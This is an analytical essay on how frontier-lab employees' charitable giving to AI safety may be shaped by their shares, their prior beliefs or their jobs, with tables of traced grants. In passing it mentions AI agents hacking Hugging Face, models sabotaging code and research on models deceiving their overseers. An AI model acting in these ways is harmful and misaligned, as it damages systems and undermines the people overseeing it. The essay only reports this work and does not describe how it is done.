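Even on AI safety, lab employees' expertise varies, because labs also employ salespeople and recruiters, who may know no more about safety research than other donors do. Wenar's argument also isn't a reason to fund research over oversight. He also told Transformer that AI companies will struggle to resist competitive pressure unless something holds the whole industry to account, so a donor who took his advice might reasonably fund oversight.

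### Measures a lab will adopt

Anthropic's new policy dropped the implied promise to pause on its own if it couldn't make its models safe enough. The company now publishes risk reports, a roadmap of safety goals and recommendations for the whole industry. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argues that if it slowed down alone, less responsible companies could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

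Karnofsky says he wants "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain". He argues that burdensome measures with modest benefits take up the time of the employees who care most about safety. Colleagues who find a measure unreasonable will comply with its wording but ignore its purpose, and may turn against safety work in general. Less burdensome measures can spread, because politicians are much more willing to require something that AI companies already do, so a practice that one careful lab adopts voluntarily could later become a legal duty for all of them.

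His reasoning was about company policy, but it also applies to grants. Suppose two research projects cost the same. One would produce a method that removes 10% of some risk, and labs have a 60% chance of adopting it because it barely slows them down. The other would produce a method that removes 50% of the risk, but labs have only a 5% chance of adopting it because it delays every new model by months. On average, the first method removes 6% of the risk and the second 2.5%. A donor who knows how labs make decisions should be better at estimating the chances of adoption.

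The answer changes if the donor can pay to raise the chance of adoption. Suppose the ambitious method already exists, and a campaign for a law requiring it would cost as much as either research project. If the campaign raised the chance of adoption from 5% to 20%, it would remove another 7.5% of the risk on average and be a better use of the money than research on the modest method.

Karnofsky accepts that his argument depends on politics, and writes that the situation might be different if there were broad support for treating AI like nuclear power. One commenter objected that a frontier lab is partly responsible for the level of that support, because Dario Amodei's public statements can strengthen or weaken it.

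The mood inside the labs has also shifted since February. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, says more than 1,200 OpenAI and Anthropic employees signed a July statement urging the White House to slow their companies down. This is apparently the petition that Anthropic itself joined, though its actual request was more cautious, for tools to pace development. Signing is a much smaller sacrifice than donating, but a campaign for a slowdown looks less hopeless than it did when Karnofsky wrote.

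Another commenter on Karnofsky's post was astonished that nobody had raised Karnofsky's financial interest. His wife co-founded Anthropic, so his household stands to gain from safety rules that cost labs little. That is a good reason to check his premises. The most important is that governments will not currently force labs to slow down, and people outside the labs can judge that for themselves.

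### Why a donor without shares might agree

A donor with no stake in any lab could prefer lab-style alignment research because other people can check the results. If a team reports that its monitor catches a model sabotaging code, another team can run the monitor on a real model and count how often it misses sabotage. A theorem about idealized agents may be correct even though nobody can tell whether today's models meet its assumptions. The effect of an advocacy campaign on a vote in Congress is even harder to measure.

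Labs can also use experimental work quickly. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of models crossing the old policy's more dangerous thresholds within two years. A donor who shares that view would expect little benefit from funding a theory that needs ten years to mature.

Scaling policies began partly outside the labs. METR developed the idea with Karnofsky in 2023, and Anthropic adopted it and was still revising its version in 2026. Karnofsky says the requirement to have such a policy now makes up much of the most promising AI regulation that has passed or come close to passing. The method mainly involved testing models for dangerous abilities and tying safeguards to the results, so it drew directly on evaluation research.

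Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks from misbehaving AI systems, is a more recent case. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Redwood was one of two key outside groups that OpenAI brought in to analyze the breach. Coefficient had given Redwood $36 million in November 2025, and its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that Redwood's work clearly would not exist without philanthropy. OpenAI used the group's skills within a year of that grant, although hiring experts to investigate an incident is a weaker sign of success than adopting their methods. Coefficient is also not a lab donor, so the case supports this kind of grant but doesn't show that lab employees are especially good at choosing such grants.

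Karnofsky's post also contains a serious argument against relying on experiments. He writes that some of the main risks may not appear until AI systems are highly advanced, which makes them hard to study beforehand. If those risks matter most, results that anyone can check on today's models may reliably answer a less important question. Someone who worries about this has a reason to fund theory, however slow it is.

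### Insiders who pay for scrutiny

Some lab donors have funded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), although critics expect such donors to avoid groups that could embarrass their employers. Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI for seven years until October 2024, co-founded AVERI to make outside audits of frontier labs normal. It works on standards and policy, and expects other organizations to do most of the auditing.

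Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that by January 2026 AVERI had raised $7.5 million toward a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff and two years of work. The donors included current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. Brundage told Kahn, "These are people who know where the bodies are buried", and said they "would love to see more accountability".

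Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, mentions "several" such donors and says that no donor provides a majority of the funding. He doesn't name them or their companies, or say how much they gave. As the recipient, he also has an interest in describing their motives generously. The gifts show that some lab employees will pay for outside scrutiny of their industry. They are not evidence about the founders, who hold most of the pledged money, because the word "non-executive" would exclude most founders.

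A gift to AVERI could still count as lab-friendly if it came from an Anthropic employee, because Anthropic accepts some outside evaluation. But AVERI wants more evaluation than the labs undergo now. A paper published at its launch describes four levels of assurance, from limited outside testing much like current practice to checks strict enough to support an international treaty. In April, *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) discussed the weaknesses of California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed.

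Working inside a lab may make people want audits. Under Anthropic's old policy, the company could have had to pause if it found that a model had crossed certain danger thresholds. Karnofsky recalls "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. But an employee who had felt that pressure would know which decisions an auditor should examine first, and so could direct a grant more precisely than most outsiders could.

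### Whether the money would do more elsewhere

Labs already spend their own money on interpretability, evaluations and training methods. If a donor pays an outside team $2 million for a study that Anthropic was about to do, the world may get the same study twice, or Anthropic may cancel its own and spend the savings on something else. The issue is additionality, meaning how much happens only because of the gift. The same $2 million might achieve more in mathematical theory or in advocacy for binding laws, which labs have less reason to fund.

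The forum user who had largely accepted Miller's forecast made a related case in *Stop donating to AI safety research* (2026), based on what philanthropists fund rather than on the labs' research budgets. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, had secured more than $30 million the year before, and MATS, a research fellowship, had received nearly $40 million from Coefficient. By her account, the largest AI safety 501(c)(4) spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, while the AI industry spent over $100 million lobbying the federal government. She argued that research helps only if labs use it, and that without legislation they can ignore it. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), by another individual donor, also rates policy and advocacy as much more neglected than technical research.

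Her figures exaggerate the gap somewhat, because they compare total grants to research groups with one group's lobbying spending. She also counted only three policy grants among the 158 that Coefficient's AI fund listed for 2025. A reader pointed out at least five others worth more than $1 million each, and she agreed that her search had not been thorough. The missed grants went to 501(c)(3) organizations, so they don't undermine her point about lobbying groups.

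One reader's experience suggests that, at least in Britain, the shortage of money does not reflect a shortage of good ways to spend it. After five or six years in advocacy and lobbying, this person wanted to move into AI safety but had seen only one or two suitable jobs in the previous six to twelve months.

Taxes complicate the choice. By the forum author's calculation, a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million in cash to a 501(c)(3) ends up only $658,750 poorer after the deduction. The donor could instead give that $658,750 to a 501(c)(4), which would have to do only about one and a half times as much good per dollar to match the larger gift. She warns that the calculation does not apply to gifts of shares, and an early Anthropic employee who gave to a 501(c)(4) would also give up the 3-to-1 match.

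However, advocacy does not always require a 501(c)(4). Another commenter noted that PauseAI US and Palisade, an AI safety group, are 501(c)(3)s and are short of money too. An employee convinced by the case for advocacy could therefore support it with matched shares. If early employees send nearly all their matched shares to research anyway, the match cannot fully explain their choice.

Defenders can reply that outside research often does what the labs' own research cannot. OpenAI employs safety researchers and still wanted Redwood's help, and no company can convincingly audit itself. Insiders may also be better than other donors at avoiding duplication, because they know which projects their lab has decided not to pursue. That reply justifies lab-style grants that fill a gap, but not paying a third team to work on a problem that two labs have already staffed well. Donors who fund what they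 know are most likely to make the second kind of grant.

### Who actually chooses the grants

The argument from inside knowledge works only if insiders use that knowledge when they give. An adviser to large donors who has talked with Anthropic staff wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that most of them would rather find a fund manager they trust than evaluate charities themselves. They lack the time, and some have found the choice stressful. The adviser works mainly on animal welfare, so these conversations may reflect how employees give outside their own field more than how they give to AI safety.

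If the account holds for AI safety too, an employee who gives $5 million to a fund uses their expertise only once, when choosing the fund. Someone who may never have trained a frontier model then picks the grants. Another forum user objected that there are few such funds and that those working on AI coordinate closely, so a few dozen people would decide where most of the money goes.

Employees could get around this by delegating only part of their giving. An interpretability researcher with $5 million to donate might put $4.5 million into a fund and spend the other $500,000 on proposals in their own specialty, where a few days of reading would be enough to judge them. Fund managers could also ask their donors for technical advice, though this would let some of the donors' preferences influence the grants again.

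Delegation also weakens the critics' case, because a manager with no lab shares and no colleagues at a lab has less reason to avoid funding people who condemn the donors' work. But donors choose their managers, and they may prefer one who already agrees with them. Smith calls Coefficient a favorite of Anthropic's executives, while Berger says it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

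## The case that shared beliefs, not shares, explain the giving

Coefficient and Anthropic's executives may favor the same grants because they come from the same small community and formed their views on AI safety together, long before Anthropic had shares to give out. On this view, the lab donors, the older safety funders and many of the groups that ask them for money would support much the same work no matter who owned the stock.

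The personal ties go back more than a decade. GiveWell (2012), the charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded, compiled notes of a conversation with Dario Amodei, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and six others. Amodei once shared a house with Karnofsky and Christiano, while he and Christiano were advising Open Philanthropy, according to *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He was still an adviser when he led safety research at OpenAI, according to his speaker biography for Microsoft's *Fireside Chat with Dario Amodei*. After he and his colleagues founded Anthropic, most of their early hires came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism, Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*.

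But the same community produced many of Anthropic's harshest critics. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI, and some prominent safety researchers had already broken with the company. A shared background therefore can't explain the giving by itself. The explanation has to be a narrower belief that some in the community reject, roughly that the best way to make AI safe is to run experiments on the most capable models.

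### What the founders believed before they were rich

The earliest evidence concerns charity in general. In *My donation for 2009 (guest post from Dario Amodei)*, published on GiveWell's blog in June 2010, Amodei explained why he had given $10,000 to VillageReach, which improves the delivery of childhood vaccines. He was a graduate student in physics and had been donating to charities in poor countries since 2006. By his own values, a tuberculosis charity was estimated to do two to three times as much good per dollar, but he chose VillageReach because he could follow each step from the delivery of the vaccines to the measured vaccination rates, and saw fewer places where something could go wrong.

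This is good evidence that Amodei took giving seriously when he had little to give. It does not show an early version of his company's preference for research whose results people can check, because he did not mention AI, and plenty of donors who like measurable charities have no opinion about interpretability.

The Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities, has the same limitation. Amodei was its 43rd signer and Amanda Askell, an early Anthropic employee, was its 67th. Jack Clark has signed too. Signers choose their own charities, so they can keep the promise by funding only malaria prevention and no AI research. Ben Mann, whom Transformer calls a co-founder although he isn't one of the seven behind the 80% pledge, published a blog post in 2019 titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Anthropic didn't exist until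 two years later, so hope of wealth from it can't have prompted the post. But effective altruists disagreed then, and still do, about which causes and which kinds of AI research deserve money.

A meeting in October 2013 is much more informative about research. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and OpenAI did not yet exist. He, Karnofsky and a computer science student named Jacob Steinhardt met the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was trying to work out the mathematical theory of a safe AI. In the transcript, Karnofsky opens by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often told one another that MIRI's strategy was bad.

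MIRI's summary (2014) lists where they disagreed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, thought that a safe AI would need transparent goals and rigorous reasoning, and that observing good behavior would not be enough. Amodei and Steinhardt expected that examining the internal state of an AI built to answer questions would not be too hard. Yudkowsky replied that such systems are often opaque at first and become only partly transparent later. According to the MIRI transcript, Amodei also said he doubted that using neural networks whose workings nobody understood would necessarily make an AI dangerous.

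So Amodei already doubted the theoretical approach, and was hopeful about looking inside AI systems, before he had a job at a frontier lab. If he now gives nothing to mathematical theory, his shares are not needed to explain that. The meeting is weaker evidence on pause advocacy, because MIRI has since turned to campaigning against the race to superintelligence, and objecting to its mathematics in 2013 doesn't imply objecting to that campaign in 2026. In fact, Amodei and Karnofsky thought at the time that it was relatively easy to rally people behind safety, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard.

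By July 2017 Amodei was at OpenAI and his preference was explicit. In an interview written up as *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), he said that the most valuable safety research also helps with present-day problems and can be done like any other machine learning, with experiments that reveal mistakes. He wanted more work on training models from human judgments, on understanding how they reach their answers and on inputs designed to fool them. When the interviewer asked why this needed altruists if companies wanted it anyway, Amodei answered that its benefits are greater in the long run than in the short run, so companies will invest too little in it. OpenAI was still a nonprofit with no shares to give its staff, which makes a financial motive unlikely, though it is harder to rule out that his job influenced his views.

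### Why they left OpenAI

The founders' explanation for leaving OpenAI links these research views to the company. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Dario Amodei said the founders had worked on safety for years, "always with an empirical bent", and were less drawn to philosophy or theory. Daniela Amodei said they wanted to make a "focused research bet" with a small group who agreed with one another, by training large models and doing safety research on them. In Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Dario Amodei said the group believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that computing power alone would not give them good values.

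The people who gave these accounts were promoting a company, and they left things out. A Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima says the departure also involved disputes over power and credit, and some former employees told Nolan that personal conflict between Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, played a part. But the founders' earlier publications support what they say about research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) and the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences both appeared years before Anthropic was founded.

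The founders' belief in large models also helped make them rich. They thought safety research needed the most capable models, so they started Anthropic to build them, and its success made their shares valuable. People who thought safety required mathematical theory, or that nobody should build such models, had little reason to join. The people who own the most Anthropic stock should therefore be unusually keen on lab-style research, even if owning shares has never changed anyone's mind. Critics could not tell from a survey that found this pattern whether the shares had any influence.

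This evidence is strong for Dario Amodei, reasonable for the other founders as a group and weak for the rest of the company. For example, an employee hired in 2026 to sell software to banks may never have had a view about MIRI. This gap matters less for the donations because the donation match gives the most generous terms to employees who joined by 2024, when a larger proportion of the staff came from the safety community.

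Founders may also keep old convictions for new reasons. A founder may have reached a view honestly in 2013 and find it very hard to give up in 2026, when doing so would mean telling 5,000 people that their work is a mistake. One way to look for this effect is to compare the founders with people who agreed with them in 2020 but never joined a lab. If those people have since moved toward campaigns for a slowdown and the founders have not, something about the company is probably keeping the founders from changing their views. The public break that Nolan describes is consistent with this, but a handful of prominent critics is too small a group to show how the views of most of the founders' former allies changed.

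### Agreeing before joining, and agreeing after

A company's staff may think alike because the company hires people who already agree with it, or because working there changes their minds. A survey taken on a single day can't distinguish between these explanations.

Comparing employees' views by years of service can mislead researchers about whether the job changes those views. Suppose a lab hires 100 people, of whom 50 prefer lab-style research and 50 prefer other approaches. Nobody changes their mind, but over three years 30 of those who prefer other approaches leave. Of the 70 people who remain, 50 prefer lab-style research, so the share has risen from 50% to 71%. Someone comparing new hires with veterans would conclude that the job had changed people's minds, when the share rose only because people who disagreed had left. To detect a real change, researchers have to survey the same people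 before they join and again years later, including those who have left.

*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, which Joe Carlsmith published about two weeks before he started at Anthropic, provides the starting point for one such comparison. He wrote that he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic, and that he would plausibly push harder for regulation. He gave advanced AI at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. He also supported global limits that would stop anyone from building superintelligence until people understand how to do it safely.

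Carlsmith worried that a company can be an echo chamber and that people absorb the views around them. He planned to stay in touch with people who think differently, but would not promise that his views would never move toward his colleagues', because he might learn something. That is fair, but it makes the test harder to interpret. If he is less worried in 2028, his new colleagues may have shown him good evidence, or he may simply have absorbed their views.

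### What each explanation predicts

The explanations do make different predictions about who will give to what, and about what happens when a donor's circumstances change.

| Comparison | If shares drive the giving | If earlier beliefs drive it | If the job drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar staff with large and small holdings | Large holders favor the lab more | Little difference | Little difference |
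| The same donor before and after selling | Giving broadens | No change | No change while still employed |
| The same employee over several years | Favors the lab more as the holding grows | Stable | Moves toward colleagues' views |
| Former staff who kept their shares | Still favor the lab | Still give as they did before joining | Giving gradually broadens |
| Like-minded donors with no lab job or shares | Give differently | Give alike | Give differently |

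Comparing donors' giving before and after they sell their shares is the most direct test of whether the shares influence it, but donors choose when to sell. Someone who has lost faith in Anthropic is likely to sell early and also to fund its critics, so the change of mind would explain both. Beliefs about giving can also prompt a sale, so unusual grants afterward may not be due to the sale. One holder of OpenAI shares wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that a post about urgent opportunities in AI safety had persuaded them to sell $200,000 more than they otherwise would have.

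A better comparison would use a difference that employees did not choose, such as the one created by Anthropic's donation match. Two engineers with 1,000 shares each, one hired in December 2024 and the other in January 2025, probably joined with similar beliefs and have spent almost the same time at the company. But if both give as much as the match allows, the earlier hire owns or directs 2,500 shares and the later one 1,250, counting the shares they keep and those in their donor-advised funds. If hundreds of such employees gave to the same kinds of charity whether they were hired before or after the cutoff, it would be hard to argue that financial exposure matters much. Researchers would have to leave out lobbying groups, because the match makes giving to them relatively more expensive for the earlier hires.

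Finding like-minded donors without a stake is also difficult. Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose crypto exchange FTX collapsed in fraud, were all early investors in Anthropic and among the largest funders of effective altruism. One commenter on the forum argued that effective altruists have a conflict of interest even if they own no Anthropic shares, because they hope that allies who do will pay for their causes. If that is right, donors with and without shares might give alike because both want the stock to rise. The grants that Open Philanthropy made before Anthropic existed are a cleaner comparison, since nobody could then hope to fund anything with Anthropic shares.

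No comparison of this kind is available for the seven founders, because all of them have enormous holdings and have worked at the company and believed in its approach since it began. As the earlier example of a costly law showed, ordinary employees have little financial reason to let the share price affect a grant. The founders are therefore the donors most likely to be influenced by their shares, but also the ones for whom that influence is hardest to separate from their beliefs. The records from before 2021 may remain the best evidence about them.

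### People who left

Jacob Coxon's resignation is the clearest case of someone acting against a financial interest. He left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop*. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still has shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. His warning was about the whole industry, and a slowdown would probably hurt OpenAI too, so it also went against his interest in those shares.

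Coxon's resignation shows that a strong belief can outweigh the prospect of a large sum, but not that it usually does. If 100 employees had similar doubts and their unvested shares kept 90 of them quiet, the public would hear only from the other ten and might conclude that the shares had no effect. His resignation was also a decision about his own work, and he might have found it easier or harder to stay and fund the company's opponents.

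Coxon did describe one way a job can shape beliefs. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors. But he sometimes sensed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help people justify pushing ahead. Someone who hears every week that a reckless rival is close behind may come to see a pause as dangerous, whatever their shares are worth.

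Like Kokotajlo, Steven Adler is a former OpenAI employee. He worked there as a safety researcher and later co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. He told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Anthropic's founders are also former OpenAI employees, who decided they could not trust its leaders.

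These former employees show that a lab job does not permanently fix a person's views, but most of them left because they already disagreed, so their criticism is weak evidence that leaving frees people to think differently. People who left for ordinary reasons, such as a move to another city, would be better evidence. If they began to fund OpenAI's critics a year or two later, while still holding its shares, that would suggest the job had influenced their giving more than the shares did.

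### What shareholders say about themselves

The Anthropic employee who commented under Carlsmith's post gave several reasons for considering social pressure a much larger source of bias than equity. Their pledge was legally binding, and they expected to donate most of their remaining shares too. They could not recall ever thinking about their shares when arguing inside the company for measures that would cost it money. They also said they put less effort into reducing their taxes than someone whose actions depended on the value of their equity would. They guessed that living in Berkeley rather than San Francisco affects a person's outlook on these questions at least ten times as much as equity does.

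The employee accepted that outsiders could reasonably suspect an influence the employee hadn't noticed. The tax argument is slightly better evidence than the rest because it concerns behavior, but people can neglect their taxes and still feel uneasy about a campaign that might ruin their employer. The employee had also come to suspect that pledging so much to charities was a mistake, because political donations might do more good. Someone trying only to protect Anthropic's research agenda would have little reason to say that.

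Carlsmith was more cautious about his own motives. He acknowledged the risk from his Anthropic equity and noted that he already owned shares in other AI-related companies, so even a job elsewhere would not have made him neutral. He also thought equity matters more for someone with influence over a company's safety decisions, who can directly trade safety against the value of the stock. His public support for limits on superintelligence seems hard to explain by shares alone, but he wrote that post before his first day, when he had not yet earned any. The post is evidence of what he believed on arrival. A similar statement after several years would be stronger evidence about the effect of equity.

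Even a completely honest donor who rejects a grant to PauseAI can report the argument that persuaded them, but can't observe whether they would have found it equally persuasive with no shares and different friends. The people who discuss their biases in public are also unusual, because they chose to write about the subject at length, and those who care most about the share price have good reason not to.

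### What selling the shares would change

The evidence suggests that beliefs, rather than shares, are the main reason the founders prefer experiments to theory, because at least one of them held that preference when he had no shares and no lab job. It is much less clear why lab donors might avoid funding pause advocacy or Anthropic's critics, because loyalty and their jobs could matter as much as anything they believed in 2013.

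If beliefs are the cause, selling the shares would not make the giving more varied. A founder could move everything into government bonds and still fund the same interpretability teams. Karnofsky made a similar point about his wife's equity in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), writing that selling it or giving it away would hardly reduce his conflict of interest because he would still be married to Anthropic's president. Selling would still remove one reason for suspicion, and it could make donors' beliefs easier to reconsider if a falling share price is part of what makes that painful.

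Adding more donors from the same community would not help much either. Suppose each of five donors has a 30% chance of wrongly dismissing an approach that turns out to matter. If they judge independently, the chance that all five dismiss it is about one in 400. If they all rely on the same belief, the chance stays at 30% no matter how many donors there are, even if none of them has a financial conflict of interest. Donors who want to guard against that would have to let people who disagree with them about how to make AI safe decide where some of their money goes.

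## What the charitable gifts show about research priorities

Outsiders can trace very little of lab donors' money to its final recipients. Gifts and grants with a known amount and a known donor or grantmaker total about $1.5 million. Current or former lab employees directed roughly $1 million of that, using other people's money or money whose owner isn't public. The rest, about $560,000, came from three people who have worked at OpenAI. No comparable list exists for gifts made with Anthropic shares, although Anthropic's staff have promised far more.

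### Large totals, hidden recipients

Weinberg reported that the donation match cost Anthropic more than $660 million between October 2025 and March 2026. The company recorded $540 million of charitable contributions in calendar year 2025. The two periods overlap by three months, so adding the figures would count some gifts twice. The match expense is the value of the shares Anthropic gave, not the amount charities have spent. If every employee had qualified for the 3-to-1 match, $660 million of matching shares would correspond to $220 million of the employees' own. The employees' part would be somewhat larger if some were later hires with a lower match.

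Only a fraction of this has become cash. In a post based partly on private information, one donation adviser estimated that employees' donor-advised funds could sell $250 million of shares in the early 2026 staff sale, while employees sold about $5 billion for themselves. The adviser warned that the post was written hastily and hadn't been checked. If the estimate is roughly right, employees got twenty times as much cash from the sale, before tax, as their charitable accounts did.

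Even the $250 million is hard to trace because of how donor-advised funds report their grants. Suppose an engineer puts $1 million of shares into an account and later recommends $300,000 for an interpretability group. The charity that runs the account makes the payment. Its tax return, which may not appear until late the following year, lists the grant alongside those recommended by other donors. The charity doesn't have to name the engineer or tell the engineer's employer about the grant.

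Recipients can choose how much to disclose about their donors. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, lists donors of $70,000 or more on its *Support us* page and marks which gifts came through donor-advised funds. AVERI says only that some lab employees gave, so those gifts can't be counted.

The founders have disclosed even less. No gift of an Anthropic founder's shares to an AI safety group is publicly known, and the only founder's gift that an official has announced in advance is to Trump Accounts, which have nothing to do with AI safety. In 2024, Sam Altman and his husband, Oliver Mulherin, signed the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Husband Among New Giving Pledge Signers*, they planned to support "technology that helps create abundance for people". Altman said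 then that he owned no OpenAI shares, so gifts under the pledge would not have counted as donations of lab shares.

### Three donors from OpenAI

OpenAI's staff gave little because the company would not let them donate their shares. Field (2025) reported in *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* that this restriction applied to current and former employees for years, until the company began allowing such donations in November 2025. Anyone who wanted to give earlier had to sell shares first and donate the cash.

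Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, listed gifts of about $360,000 of his own money in *My 2025 donations (so far)* (Ngo, 2025). This was more than ten times what he had given in any earlier year, because he had cashed out some of his OpenAI shares for the first time. He drew up the list while deciding whether to take part in OpenAI's new donation round.

The other two donors are Girish Sastry and Leo Gao. Sastry is a former OpenAI policy researcher whose $100,000 gift appears on Epoch's page. Gao has worked on interpretability at OpenAI. Manifund's *Find funding fast* reports that he had made ten grants of $10,000, mainly for technical safety work, but doesn't list the recipients.

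| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Date | Main work | Lab-style? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo | Lightcone | $100,000 | 2025 | Online forum and conference venue | No |
| Ngo | Sahil, a researcher | $100,000 | 2025 | "Live theory", a conceptual research program | No |
| Ngo | Alignment of Complex Systems | $50,000 | 2025 | Philosophical and technical research | Unclear |
| Ngo | Janus, a pseudonymous researcher | $50,000 | 2025 | Exploratory experiments with language models | Unclear |
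| Ngo | Inference Magazine | about $25,000 | 2025 | Public debate on very rapid AI progress | No |
| Ngo | Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel | $20,000 | 2025 | Conferences on the theory of idealized agents | No |
| Ngo | Palladium | $15,000 | 2025 | Magazine on governance and politics | No |
| Sastry | Epoch AI | $100,000 | December 2025 | Research on robotics | No |
| Gao | Ten recipients | $100,000 | 2026 | Mostly technical safety work | Unclear |

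None of this money clearly went to lab-style alignment research. The unclear gifts total $200,000, so lab-style research received between zero and 36% of the money. Some grants, such as the one to Janus, are hard to classify. Janus's work consists of experiments on current models, which fits half of the definition. But Ngo valued it because it might lead to new ways of understanding AI, and labs publish little work like it.

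Ngo's donations go against the critics' prediction about research. He funded the kind of theory that Amodei doubted in 2013. He also gave $100,000 to Lightcone, whose head, Oliver Habryka, is an outspoken critic of the labs. Ngo had sold only part of his OpenAI stake, so if owning shares pushed people toward the company's research program, it should have had some effect on him.

His gifts are a poor guide to what other donors would fund, though. He at first saw himself as giving on behalf of the AI safety community, but later decided that a small donor with unusual views does more good by backing what he is unusually excited about. Looking back, he would not have paid for the debate, and he was no longer keen on public outreach. Gifts chosen on that principle will differ from other donors' gifts, whether or not those donors favor their labs' approach.

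Ngo's independence did not lead him to fund campaigns for regulation either. He is uninterested in almost all of the AI governance work that others in the community support, apparently because he disagrees with its approach. He planned to spend most of his next year's giving on research assistants for himself, and hoped that other people made rich by AI labs would do the same. If many of them did, their giving would reflect their own research interests even more closely. An interpretability researcher's assistants, for example, would probably work on interpretability.

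### Lab employees with other people's money

Manifund, a charity that handles grants for AI safety and related causes, offers a second set of records. It gives each of its "regrantors", people it trusts, a budget to distribute as they like, and publishes each grant with the regrantor's name. Several regrantors have worked at Anthropic or OpenAI.

These grants show what lab employees think is worth funding, but mostly not what they would fund with their own money. An anonymous donor's $1.5 million covered most of the budgets Manifund announced for the first round in 2023. For the 2025 round, Manifund had raised $2.25 million from outside donors when it named its first ten regrantors. It started asking lab employees to pay for part of their own budgets only in 2026 because, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, they used to have "taste, but not liquidity".

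Manifund considers the grant to Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains, the most successful of the early grants. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in the company's safety work, was the main contributor to the $143,200 grant, which he and three other regrantors made in 2023. Richardson explains in *What makes a good "regrant"?* that Hubinger had mentored the group's founder, Jesse Hoogland, and so knew things about him that an ordinary donor would not. Hoogland said the grant was his group's first research funding and let the group start months earlier.

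Timaeus later merged with Resolution and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety grant Coefficient has made. Manifund's grants relied on one insider's knowledge of one person, and Manifund calculates that, as an investment, the $143,000 would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million. But Manifund was raising money when it published the figure and was highlighting its best grants. The later grant also shows only that another funder from the same community agreed with Hubinger, not that the research made AI safer.

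Hubinger, fellow Anthropic team leader Tristan Hume, and a third regrantor also gave $335,000 to Apollo Research between August and December 2023. Apollo tests whether AI models will deceive the people overseeing them, and has since tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. This funding is weaker evidence that insiders find projects that others miss, because Open Philanthropy and another fund had already given Apollo $2 million.

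Hume's reasons for supporting the research fellowship MATS fit the critics' account of familiarity unusually well. On his Manifund grant page, he praised the people he had met there, citing Marius Hobbhahn, whose interpretability research during the program had helped inform the strategy of Anthropic's interpretability team. Employees who can see whether research is useful to their company may naturally judge its quality that way, but a donor who relied on that test alone would keep funding research on questions his company already wanted answered.

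Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, directed $200,000 to Epoch for a new benchmark, a standard test of what AI models can do. Epoch dates the grant to January 2025. Richardson doubted that this was a good use of the program because the proposal was confidential, Epoch already had large funders, and labs can use difficult tests with checkable answers to train more capable models. OpenAI had commissioned an earlier Epoch math benchmark. Grants for evaluations can therefore help labs develop their products as well as help their critics.

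Hubinger made one grant that supports the opposite conclusion. He and Joel Becker, then an independent regrantor, together gave about $37,000 to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology that had been running on $35,000 a year. According to Becker, philanthropists had been reluctant to fund work on China, partly for political reasons.

The most recent figures are from 2026, when Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, directed $150,000 to four projects. Of this, $100,000 went to Forethought, a group that studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. The rest went to CaML, which works on making AI models care about animals ($26,685); an effort to get more countries to screen orders for synthetic DNA ($13,315); and Transluce, which builds tools for examining and testing models ($10,000). His public page lists the three deposits that funded these grants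 but not who made them, so some or all of the money may have been his own.

Forethought's research is neither experimental nor obviously useful to Anthropic's business. Perez wrote that it was among the biggest influences on his own safety research and led him to questions he would otherwise have missed. Doing technical work seems to have made him value a quite different kind of research.

### Counting the grants

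The table below sorts both sets of records. A grant is "unclear" if the description doesn't establish its main product, or if it supports people who may do several kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Donors' own money | Money from others, or from an unknown source |
|---|---|---|
| Lab-style | None | 5 grants, $715,000 |
| Unclear | 12 grants, $200,000 | 2 grants, $105,000 |
| Not lab-style | 6 grants, $360,000 | 4 grants, $165,000 |
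| Total | 18 grants, $560,000 | 11 grants, $985,000 |

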